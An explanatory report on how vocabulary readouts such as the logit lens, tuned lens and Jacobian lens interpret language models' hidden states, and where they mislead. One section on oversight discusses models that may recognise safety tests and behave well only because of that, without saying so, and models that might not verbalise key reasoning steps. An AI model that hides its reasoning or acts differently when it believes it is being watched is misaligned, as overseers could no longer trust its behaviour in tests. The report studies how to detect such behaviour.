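# When Vocabulary Readouts Mislead About a Language Model's Internal Reasoning

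## How a language model's hidden states are turned into words

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by taking in a prompt and computing a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The network produces many intermediate vectors along the way, which are long, unlabeled lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, often make these vectors readable by comparing them with the words the model can output and listing the closest matches. Methods of this kind are called vocabulary readouts. They take little computation, and they sometimes produce words that fit the model's task well but appear nowhere in its text. Whether such a word reveals what the model is computing depends on how the readout works and what claim the word is used to support.

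### From a prompt to a prediction

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet it is hard to see how a model could get to 8 without identifying the animal. A concept like this, used to reach an answer but never stated, is an unspoken intermediate.

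The model starts by splitting the prompt into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while rarer words take several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens*. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 and 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model then looks up each token's row in a table called the input embedding. Each row is a vector of fixed width (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2), and a token such as "webs" has the same row in every prompt. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position. Most newer ones encode position later, in the attention step, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

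From here on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, always from earlier tokens to later ones and never backwards. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

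$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one position is a hidden state, also called an activation. If our prompt comes to eleven tokens, a 48-layer model produces 528 of them. Somewhere in that grid, on a plausible account, attention brings "animal", "spins" and "webs" together at one position and an MLP adds whatever the model has stored about spiders.

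After the last layer $L$, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, then turns it into scores called logits: $z_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$. A token scores highly when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state (longer rows also have an advantage). Softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

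$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

so a token that scores two points above another gets about 7.4 times its probability. The model computes such a distribution at every position, but only the one at the final "is" decides how the text continues. To write more than one token, it appends its choice to the prompt and runs again.

### The logit lens

The unembedding normally acts on the last layer alone. Nothing prevents a researcher from applying it earlier, though, because every hidden state has the same width. That is the logit lens. For a hidden state $h$ from any layer and position, it computes

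$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

and lists the tokens that come out on top.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying it to the 48-layer GPT-2 as the model processed part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. In the earliest layers, the lists looked like nonsense or like crude guesses that had the right part of speech and little else. They improved with depth, and by the middle layers the model's eventual answer was usually near the top. After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for a while, then became a comma (the abstract continues with "billion"). After "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive". The input tokens almost never appeared in the lists.

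It is not obvious that the logit lens should work. As nostalgebraist observed, a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer begin by rotating the vector it receives. It would keep all the information and make identical predictions, but the logit lens would return gibberish. Two features of real transformers make this arrangement less likely. Layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so whatever a layer doesn't change stays in the same coordinates. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

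Zhang and colleagues likewise trace the logit lens to this additive structure, which also allows a fairly exact statement of what the lens measures. Write $u_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds. Normalization mostly amounts to a rescaling, and with that set aside the final scores split into two parts:

$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} W_U u_k.$$

The logit lens reads the first term, which is the direct contribution of $h_\ell$ to the output scores. The second term contains everything the later layers do in response to $h_\ell$. A model might represent "spider" at layer 20 so that layer 25 can look up how many legs a spider has. That use runs entirely through the second term, so the first term need not give "spider" a high score. A token may also score high at layer 20 because of a contribution that later layers cancel.

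In practice, the logit lens does sometimes show "spider". *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the lens to the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Of the layers shown, the lower ones gave filler words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is a single prompt, and as the tutorial notes, a list with "spider" in it looks convincing partly because we already know the answer.

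The lens can also miss information that the model has. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text that uses the word "plasma" and then repeats the phrase leading up to it. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranked the word poorly at that position until the very last layers. A later addition to the post reports that the word stayed unusually well preserved through the layers at the position of the first "plasma". The information was therefore probably in the grid all along, but the readout at the position where the model made its prediction did not show it. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" to convey that the tool shows only part of what is there.

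Two refinements are meant to correct for the change of coordinates between layers by applying a matrix before the unembedding. The tuned lens uses a map for each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, uses a layer's average first-order effect on present and future outputs.

### One word, many vectors

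All these methods describe a hidden state using a fixed list of words, but hidden states change with context. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe store one vector per word, called a static word vector. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) uses the standard example of "bank", which has the same static vector in "bank account" as in "bank of the river". A contextual representation is instead the vector that a word receives in a particular text.

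A language model contains both static and contextual representations. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) bases its study on this point. The rows of the input embedding and the unembedding are static (in GPT-2 the two are the same matrix), while hidden states are contextual. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) traced the change from static to contextual in GPT-2 Small, using a paragraph that contains "bank" four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice the edge of a river. They broke each hidden state into statistically distinctive components and labelled these by hand. The four occurrences were identical at the input embedding but differed in later layers, where one riverside "bank" gained components for water, sitting and open areas, and the first financial one gained components for money and investment.

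A human reader takes the last "bank" in the paragraph to mean a riverbank, because the sentence goes on to mention earth and a river. Its hidden state had strong financial components, because the model can't attend to later words and the ones just before it were about counters, accounts and vaults. A hidden state reflects the text so far, so someone who judges a readout against the whole sentence may call it wrong when it is accurate.

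The logit lens scores a contextual vector against static ones. The unembedding has only one row for "bank", whichever sense the model has arrived at. A deeper problem is that a middle layer may store a concept in a different direction from the one the unembedding uses to output the word. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review its paper, discusses this problem in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Nanda argues that intermediate steps must be in the residual stream in some form, since everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through it. That argument doesn't involve the vocabulary, and Nanda finds it surprising that applying the unembedding to middle layers works even somewhat.

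Nanda's best guess at the reason is that, over training, the direction in which a model stores a concept could come to partly align with the direction that outputs the word for it. On reading "Michael Jordan", for example, a model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it has any indication which will be useful. Many later computations may use "basketball", so it helps to store the concept in one consistent direction, and one of those computations is outputting the word. On this account the match is approximate, and it fails for concepts that have no token. Many models write numbers one digit at a time, for instance, so they have no single token for twenty-two, though they may well have a direction for it.

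The alternative is to take the reference from the hidden states themselves. An activation-based concept vector is the average hidden state over texts that involve a concept, minus the average over a baseline. The Anthropic researchers, for example, asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts.

### Four things a readout of "spider" might show

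Suppose a readout from a middle layer ranks "spider" first. People tend to move quickly from this result to a statement about the model's reasoning, but that inference involves at least four different claims.

The most modest claim is that the concept is present, meaning that the hidden state carries information about spiders. A word's high rank does not guarantee this, because rank also depends on the unembedding. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a course page on interpretability, discusses the finding that a model translating French into Chinese gives English words in its middle layers. The model may work through English, or an unembedding trained mostly on English may map almost any vector onto English tokens. Checking for presence therefore requires prompts with a known intermediate step, comparison prompts without that step, and preferably a second method that does not use the vocabulary.

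When a readout shows "spider", the model is often not about to say "spider", as one can check by looking at its output. The Anthropic researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. The next token was "edly", which ranked first only in the final few layers.

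The claim that a model uses a concept is causal, so readouts alone cannot settle it. Testing it requires changing the hidden state during the run and checking whether the output changes. On the spider prompt, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same team also gave the model Spanish passages with four kinds of task, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using the language of the text through something other than the direction the readout had identified. Intervening on a concept's vector therefore tests whether the model uses that vector, and the model may use the concept without it.

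The strongest claim is that the model is reasoning about spiders, meaning that it identified the animal and then used that result in a further step. "Webs" and "spider" occur together so often that association alone could put the word in a readout, even if the model inferred nothing. Nanda considers a subtler alternative for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model may never go from champagne to France and then to Paris, but instead combine a general "Frenchness" with a separate signal that the answer should be a capital. Nanda doubts that this explains Anthropic's results, but finding "France" in a list was not enough to rule it out. That requires evidence that the steps occur in the right order and that changing an earlier step changes what follows.

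The claims build on one another, so this report presents the evidence in a similar order. It starts with measurements of word vectors and the mathematics of the lenses, which bear on whether a vocabulary direction can represent a concept at all. Tests with a known intermediate step and comparisons with contextual activations then show how often it does. Interventions test whether the model uses the direction. The report then turns to studies that infer a whole line of reasoning from readouts, and to attempts to use readouts to catch misbehaviour.

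### Why overseers want to read hidden states

People who oversee AI systems mostly read what the systems write, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they answer. Nanda considers this very useful for now because a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers, so it does better on hard tasks when it writes down intermediate results. More capable models can fit more steps into a single pass, so they might not write down the steps an overseer would most like to see. Nanda therefore wants readouts of hidden states as a complement and a backup.

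One worry is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, without saying so in its output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) defines unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects recognition of an evaluation but does not cause the model to write anything acknowledging it. The Anthropic researchers report possible cases. In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts, and suppressing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

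Nanda would treat such a readout as a moderate reason to suspect that the model had recognized the test. In the review, Nanda expects many false positives and rates the Jacobian lens higher for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Nanda also questions the suppression result, because steering a model away from certain words may change what it writes, and so what it does, without revealing why it originally behaved well. An auditor who finds "fake" in a list has some evidence that the concept was present, but to decide whether to trust the test, the auditor also needs to know whether the good behaviour depended on that concept.

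## What measurements of static and contextual word vectors show

A vocabulary readout scores hidden states against static vectors, so what it can detect depends partly on how far context moves a word's hidden state from any fixed vector. Researchers have measured this shift since 2019. The early figures come from models that are now outdated, and some of those figures depend more on the measure used than on the models.

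### How far a word's vector moves with its context

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), Ethayarajh asked whether a model in effect has one vector for each sense of a word or a new one for every context. A Stanford AI Lab post on the study gives the example of "mouse", for which a model might have one vector for the rodent and one for the device, or a different vector for every sentence containing the word. Ethayarajh tested ELMo, a recurrent network which has two hidden layers, and 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2.

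The basic tool is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ in $n$ different contexts:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j, h_k).$$

A layer that ignored context would have a self-similarity of 1. In all three models, self-similarity fell with depth, and it was lowest in GPT-2's last layer. The words that varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which don't really have multiple meanings. So much of the variation comes from the range of contexts a word appears in, not from ambiguity.

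These values need a baseline because hidden states are anisotropic, meaning they tend to point in similar directions regardless of the word. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means a word's occurrences resemble one another less than unrelated words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-word average.

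The study's most striking number comes from a different measure, maximum explainable variance. Stack a word's hidden states as the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, and compute

$$\mathrm{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

the share of variance along the single best direction. Ethayarajh treats this as an upper bound on how well one static vector could replace the contextual ones. After subtraction of a random-word baseline, it averaged under 5% in every layer of all three models. The raw figure was also under 5% for ELMo and BERT, and about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2.

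The published figures appear to describe variation *around* a word's average vector, so they probably don't show that a fixed vector misses 95% of a hidden state. The formula as printed doesn't subtract the average vector first, but principal component analysis normally does, and the figures make little sense otherwise. If vectors of equal length have an average cosine of $c$, a single direction accounts for at least about $c$ of their total squared length. Even random words in GPT-2's middle layers have an average cosine of 0.6, so without the subtraction the raw figure should be above 60%, not 30%. With the subtraction, a word whose hidden states all had the same large component plus a little noise in every direction would score close to zero, even though its average vector would be an excellent substitute for each of them.

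The result is better evidence on the question about "mouse". If a word's hidden states formed two tight clusters, one per sense, most of the variation would lie along the line between the clusters and the score would be high. The score was low, which supports Ethayarajh's conclusion that these models don't simply pick from a short list of senses.

### A few coordinates can dominate the comparison

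Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the anisotropy to a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

so one can average each term over many random pairs of tokens and see which coordinates supply the total. They did this with 500,000 pairs from Wikipedia. They then deleted the top three coordinates, recomputed every cosine, and checked how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained.

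| Vectors | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest coordinate | Variance explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.46 | 38% | 80% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 15% |
| word2vec (static) | 0.13 | 3% | 99% |
| GloVe (static) | 0.10 | 11% | 95% |

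The vectors in each of these transformers have 768 coordinates. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate stayed fixed at 180, two vectors with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In BERT's layer 11, cosine similarity depended almost entirely on three coordinates.

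Timkey and van Schijndel's correction is to standardize each coordinate, using its mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over a corpus:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the outlying coordinates there also vary widely. After standardization, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. Whitening, which the next section covers, also removes correlations between coordinates.

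Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements with the five most dominant coordinates removed. In every layer of every model, the average cosine similarity between random tokens was at most 0.25 and self-similarity was high. The cosine measure was therefore largely responsible for the earlier impression that GPT-2's last layer kept almost no information about which word it was processing.

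Models vary in how much they depend on these coordinates. In the 2021 study, setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely altered the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked at the last layers of eight newer decoders, which predict text from left to right. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% for at least half of all inputs. Zeroing the 38 outliers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, and zeroing 12 in Llama 3 8B cut it from 49.2% to 41.8%. Gemma 9B and OPT 13B lost less than half a point. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%.

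This mechanism affects vocabulary readouts directly because it involves the unembedding. The unembedding rows for frequent tokens tend to have higher values on these outlier coordinates, so a large activation there raises the scores of words like "the" and "in". When a rarer word fits, the other coordinates have to outweigh this effect. A readout taken close to the output is therefore biased towards common words. Standardizing would remove much of that bias, which may help when comparing meanings, but the result would be further from what the model computes. Most of the last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so the same mechanism may not explain the filler words that a logit lens gives in middle layers.

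Recent multilingual models are still anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of vectors, at the layers where languages share the most. The two model families with the most extreme values, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the best at transferring what they had learned between languages, so the problem seems to lie with some of the measurements rather than the models.

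### Averaging a word over many contexts

Even if no fixed vector matches every occurrence of a word, the average over many occurrences might be informative. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested this by turning contextual vectors into static ones. They collected sentences containing a word, ran them through a model, averaged the vectors of the word's pieces within each sentence, then averaged over sentences. This worked better than taking the minimum or maximum of each coordinate, and much better than feeding in the word by itself, which the models had probably never seen in training.

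The vectors were judged by whether their cosines ranked word pairs in the same order as people did. With a million sentences for about 2,000 words, the 24-layer BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.52 on SimLex-999, a standard set of similarity ratings, compared with 0.44 for word2vec and 0.37 for GloVe. BERT's results use the best layer for each test, but a single fixed layer also beat both older methods on all four tests. A later method, in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021), distils contextual vectors into static ones through training.

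With few sentences, the first quarter of the layers did best. As the number of sentences grew, the best layer moved deeper. On SimLex-999, it was layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, layer 6 with 500,000 and layer 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues explain that vectors from deeper layers vary more between contexts, so more occurrences of a word must be averaged to bring out what they share. The same should hold for activation-based concept vectors, which are also averages of hidden states. A vector made from a few texts at a deep layer will contain much that is peculiar to those texts.

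Averaging discards whatever distinguishes one use of a word from another. The average for "bank" blends its financial and riverside uses in proportions set by the corpus. Averaging also works better for some models than others. On RG65, another set of similarity ratings, the averaged vectors from 12-layer GPT-2 scored 0.52, below GloVe's 0.69, although GPT-2 is far more capable as a language model. Part of that gap probably comes from using raw cosines for the comparison. Timkey and van Schijndel built static vectors in the same way and found that standardizing GPT-2's vectors improved their agreement with human ratings.

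### Two fixed vectors for a token, or none for a word

A distilled average is chosen to represent a word well, while training shapes the rows of the unembedding to predict the next token. Some models, like GPT-2, also use these rows as the input embedding, which is called weight tying. Many larger models, including DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 from 8 billion parameters up, use separate matrices for the two. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 tie them.

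Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the two roles in a version of the open model OLMo-1B with separate input and output matrices. The average cosine between a token's input row and its output row was 0.01, so the directions were practically unrelated. To test whether the matrices held the same information in different coordinates, the researchers also fitted the best linear map from one to the other, which raised the average cosine to only 0.57.

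Lopardo and colleagues then compared both matrices with the single matrix of a tied OLMo-1B, again after a linear fit. The tied matrix was closer to the separate output matrix (0.72) than to the input matrix (0.53), because early in training about 70% of the learning signal reaching it comes from its output role. When they made the input signal five times stronger, the matrix moved slightly towards the input side (from 0.216 to 0.222 at an early checkpoint), which supports this explanation. However, they had only one training run per setting, and the two released models were trained on different versions of the data.

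"The static vector for spider" may mean either of two quite different vectors, and a vocabulary readout uses the one trained to predict "spider" as the next token. Tying the input and output matrices doesn't make early layers easier to read. A tuned lens's prediction from the input layer of the tied OLMo-1B differed from the model's final prediction by 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 bits for the untied version.

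Other words have no row of their own because the tokenizer splits them, so the model has to assemble them from the pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this assembly by splitting words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token. They took the hidden state at the last piece, two layers from the top, and computed its cosine with the hidden state of the unsplit word. The cosine was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

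These differences affected the model's next-token predictions. Its top prediction after a split word matched its top prediction after the unsplit word 78% of the time for the best-reconstructed fifth of words, but only 24% of the time for the worst fifth. The model continued sensibly with "technology" after "ad" plus "vanced", but after "advance" plus "d" it suggested "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

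The researchers located the assembly by transplanting components from successful runs into failed ones. Much of it happened in layer 1 (counting from zero), where attention brought a signal from the first piece to the last and the MLP combined it with what was already there. Across twelve models, assembly took place in the first 6% to 30% of layers. By the middle of the network, a word like "Colosseum" may therefore have its own vector at its last piece, even though a vocabulary readout can show it only as fragments or related words. Busigin and Pinter couldn't test such words directly because their method requires a single-token version.

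### Word senses in current models

A word's identity also becomes harder to read deeper in the network. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of 25 models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. One probe predicted a word's base form ("walk" from "walked") and another its grammatical form. In English, accuracy on grammatical form stayed at 90% or more through most of the depth, while accuracy on the base form started at 80% to 100% and declined. However, the base-form probes did no better than probes trained on random labels for each word, so their early success could come from recognizing individual spellings, without any shared representation of "walk" and "walked".

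Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used a probe that resembles a vocabulary readout. It applied a learned map to each hidden state of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and scored the result against the rows of the input embedding, with the current token as the right answer. Accuracy was high in early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before dropping again near the output. The token's static vector is therefore the poorest guide to the hidden state in the middle layers, where an overseer would most like to find intermediate steps. Those layers may still be rich in information about other concepts, which the probe could not detect.

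Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each word they wrote two sentences with different senses, such as a cat chasing a mouse and a wireless mouse that needs batteries, and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the word's two hidden states. The states moved apart and then partly back together, whereas Ethayarajh had found that words become steadily more context-specific with depth. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle and fell to 0.42 in late ones. In GPT-2, the averages were 0.07, 0.22 and 0.17. But the next-token predictions that a logit lens gave for the two contexts kept diverging and differed most at the end.

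Some of that distance does not come from word senses. One of the sentence pairs contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". At "bank", the models have not yet processed "river" or "deposit". In a control that addressed part of this problem, the researchers reordered sentences without changing the sense of a word. Its median distance in the middle layers of Llama was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for ambiguous pairs. In GPT-2, the late drop in distance also coincides with rising anisotropy, which raises all cosine similarities. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that anisotropy in decoders usually peaks in the middle layers, which would reduce distances there and so work against their result, but Timkey and van Schijndel's figures for GPT-2 show the opposite.

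To see whether the remaining difference mattered, Scott and colleagues took the hidden state at the ambiguous word from one context and put it into the other. In early layers, about a quarter to a third of the model's top ten predictions matched the context the state had come from. That share rose to roughly two thirds to four fifths in middle layers and about 95% in late layers. The late figure is nearly inevitable, because the swap replaces the whole vector from which the model is about to predict. Still, the swapped vectors were not very far apart by cosine, and which one the model received determined the prediction.

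How much of a hidden state a static vector leaves out can be a poor guide to how much the omitted part affects the model's predictions. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate accounted for 97% of the average cosine, yet zeroing it hardly changed the predictions. In GPT-2's late layers, a cosine distance of only 0.17 between two uses of a word was enough to change what the model predicted next.

It may even arise without serving any purpose. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split a word's average hidden state in a grammatical class into separate contributions:

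$$M(i, c) = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i, c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ depends on the word (say, "walk"), $\beta(c)$ depends on the class (say, verbs), and $\gamma(i, c)$ is specific to "walk" as a verb. In six pretrained transformers, $\gamma$ was always present and grew with depth, so adding a general verb vector to a static vector for "walk" would not reproduce the vector for "walk" as a verb. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no such word-specific effects. Even on those languages, networks with a nonlinear layer often developed a small $\gamma$, which the test detected in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance.

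All these studies measure words that appear in the text. The word "spider" does not appear in the prompt about webs, so the studies give no direct estimate of how much of that concept a vocabulary direction would capture. Even such an estimate would not show what the model uses. Testing that would require removing from the hidden state everything about spiders that the "spider" row leaves out, then checking whether the model still answers 8.

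## The mathematics of vocabulary directions and activation directions

Judging how much of a concept a vocabulary direction captures requires a second vector to represent the whole concept. Researchers have several methods for computing this vector, and two methods can give nearly perpendicular results even when both vectors belong to the same mechanism. A small overlap may therefore mean that the vocabulary direction misses most of the concept, or only that the two vectors have different functions.

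### Five vectors for one concept

Let $h$ be a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $w_v$ the unembedding row for token $v$. If we ignore the final normalization, the logit lens gives token $v$ the score $w_v \cdot h$. The logit lens direction for "spider" is therefore $w_{\text{spider}}$ at every layer.

The logit lens in effect replaces everything the later layers add with zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, pointed out that these additions may be far from zero on average, so they put a learned constant $b_\ell$ in their place. They also looked at the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. It drifts from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one, a sign that the layers don't share one set of coordinates. A learned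 matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for this, and the tuned lens scores a token by

$$w_v \cdot (A_\ell h + b_\ell) = (A_\ell^\top w_v)\cdot h + w_v \cdot b_\ell.$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_v \log (p_v/q_v)$, between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q$, without using the actual next token. The last term of the score doesn't involve $h$, so a tuned lens can improve its predictions without using the hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that this happened in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where $A_\ell$ was close to the identity and $b_\ell$ supplied nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens.

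The Jacobian lens gets its matrix from slopes. The Jacobian of a function is a table in which entry $(i,j)$ gives the change in output coordinate $i$ per unit of change in input coordinate $j$, for very small changes. The Anthropic researchers average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average is taken over a thousand prompts, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped one layer short of the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The score of token $v$ is $w_v \cdot J_\ell h = (J_\ell^\top w_v)\cdot h$, so the J-lens vector for "spider" is the "spider" row of $W_U J_\ell$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens.

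The final normalization changes this slightly. In many models it divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, the exact score, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it, is

$$\frac{(J_\ell^\top \Gamma\, w_v)\cdot h}{\mathrm{rms}(J_\ell h)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every token and can't affect the ranking. The gains can.

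The other two recipes use activations. The first gives the activation-based concept vector for concept $c$, $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_0$, the concept's mean hidden state minus the baseline's. The second multiplies $m_c$ by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to give $\Sigma^{-1} m_c$, the linear discriminant direction from statistics. The Anthropic researchers' "template lens" uses this direction, with a small term added to $\Sigma$ to keep the inversion stable.

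| Recipe | Vector | What one does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $w_v$ | multiply with $h$ to get a score |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell^\top w_v$ | multiply with $h$ and add $w_v \cdot b_\ell$ |
| J-lens | $J_\ell^\top w_v$ | multiply with $h$ to get a score |
| Mean difference | $m_c$ | add to $h$ to move it towards the concept |
| Mean difference times inverse covariance | $\Sigma^{-1} m_c$ | multiply with $h$ to get a score |

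### A readout in the wrong coordinates

A model with two-dimensional hidden states is enough to show what the matrices correct. Let the unembedding rows be $(1, 0)$ for "spider" and $(0, 1)$ for "the". At some middle layer the hidden state is $h = (0.2, 1.0)$, and the layers after it swap the two coordinates. The logit lens gives "spider" 0.2 and "the" 1.0, so "the" comes first. The swap is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere:

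$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (1.0,\ 0.2).$$

The corrected scores are 1.0 for "spider" and 0.2 for "the", which match the model's actual output scores. A tuned lens could do equally well here. The J-lens vector for "spider" is $J^\top (1,0) = (0,1)$, which is the unembedding row for "the". The logit lens and the J-lens therefore use perpendicular vectors for "spider", and a researcher who relied on the logit lens would conclude that this layer held a filler word.

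In a residual network, the later layers produce the swap by adding $(0.8, -0.8)$, the part of the final score that the logit lens leaves out.

In Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token was near 0 in the first third of the network, rose to about 0.7 over the next fifth of the depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers. The low early values probably don't reflect a simple rotation, because the J-lens vectors at those depths occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space.

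Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found the coordinate problem in a transformer built from units that are meant to be easy to interpret. The outputs of units in the middle of the network were unreadable through the raw unembedding, and a tuned lens showed the computation behind a completion several layers earlier. Even with the change of coordinates, only about half of the feed-forward units decoded to a category of words, although most responded to something specific. The concepts that failed to decode were the abstract ones.

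### Vectors for measuring and vectors for adding

A J-lens vector and a mean difference are different kinds of object, even for the same concept. The dot product of a J-lens vector with a hidden state is a number, while a mean difference is a change in the hidden state. They are related like a list of prices and a list of quantities bought. Switching one item from kilograms to grams multiplies its quantity by 1,000 and divides its price by 1,000. The bill stays the same, but the angle between the two lists can change, so the angle has no fixed meaning.

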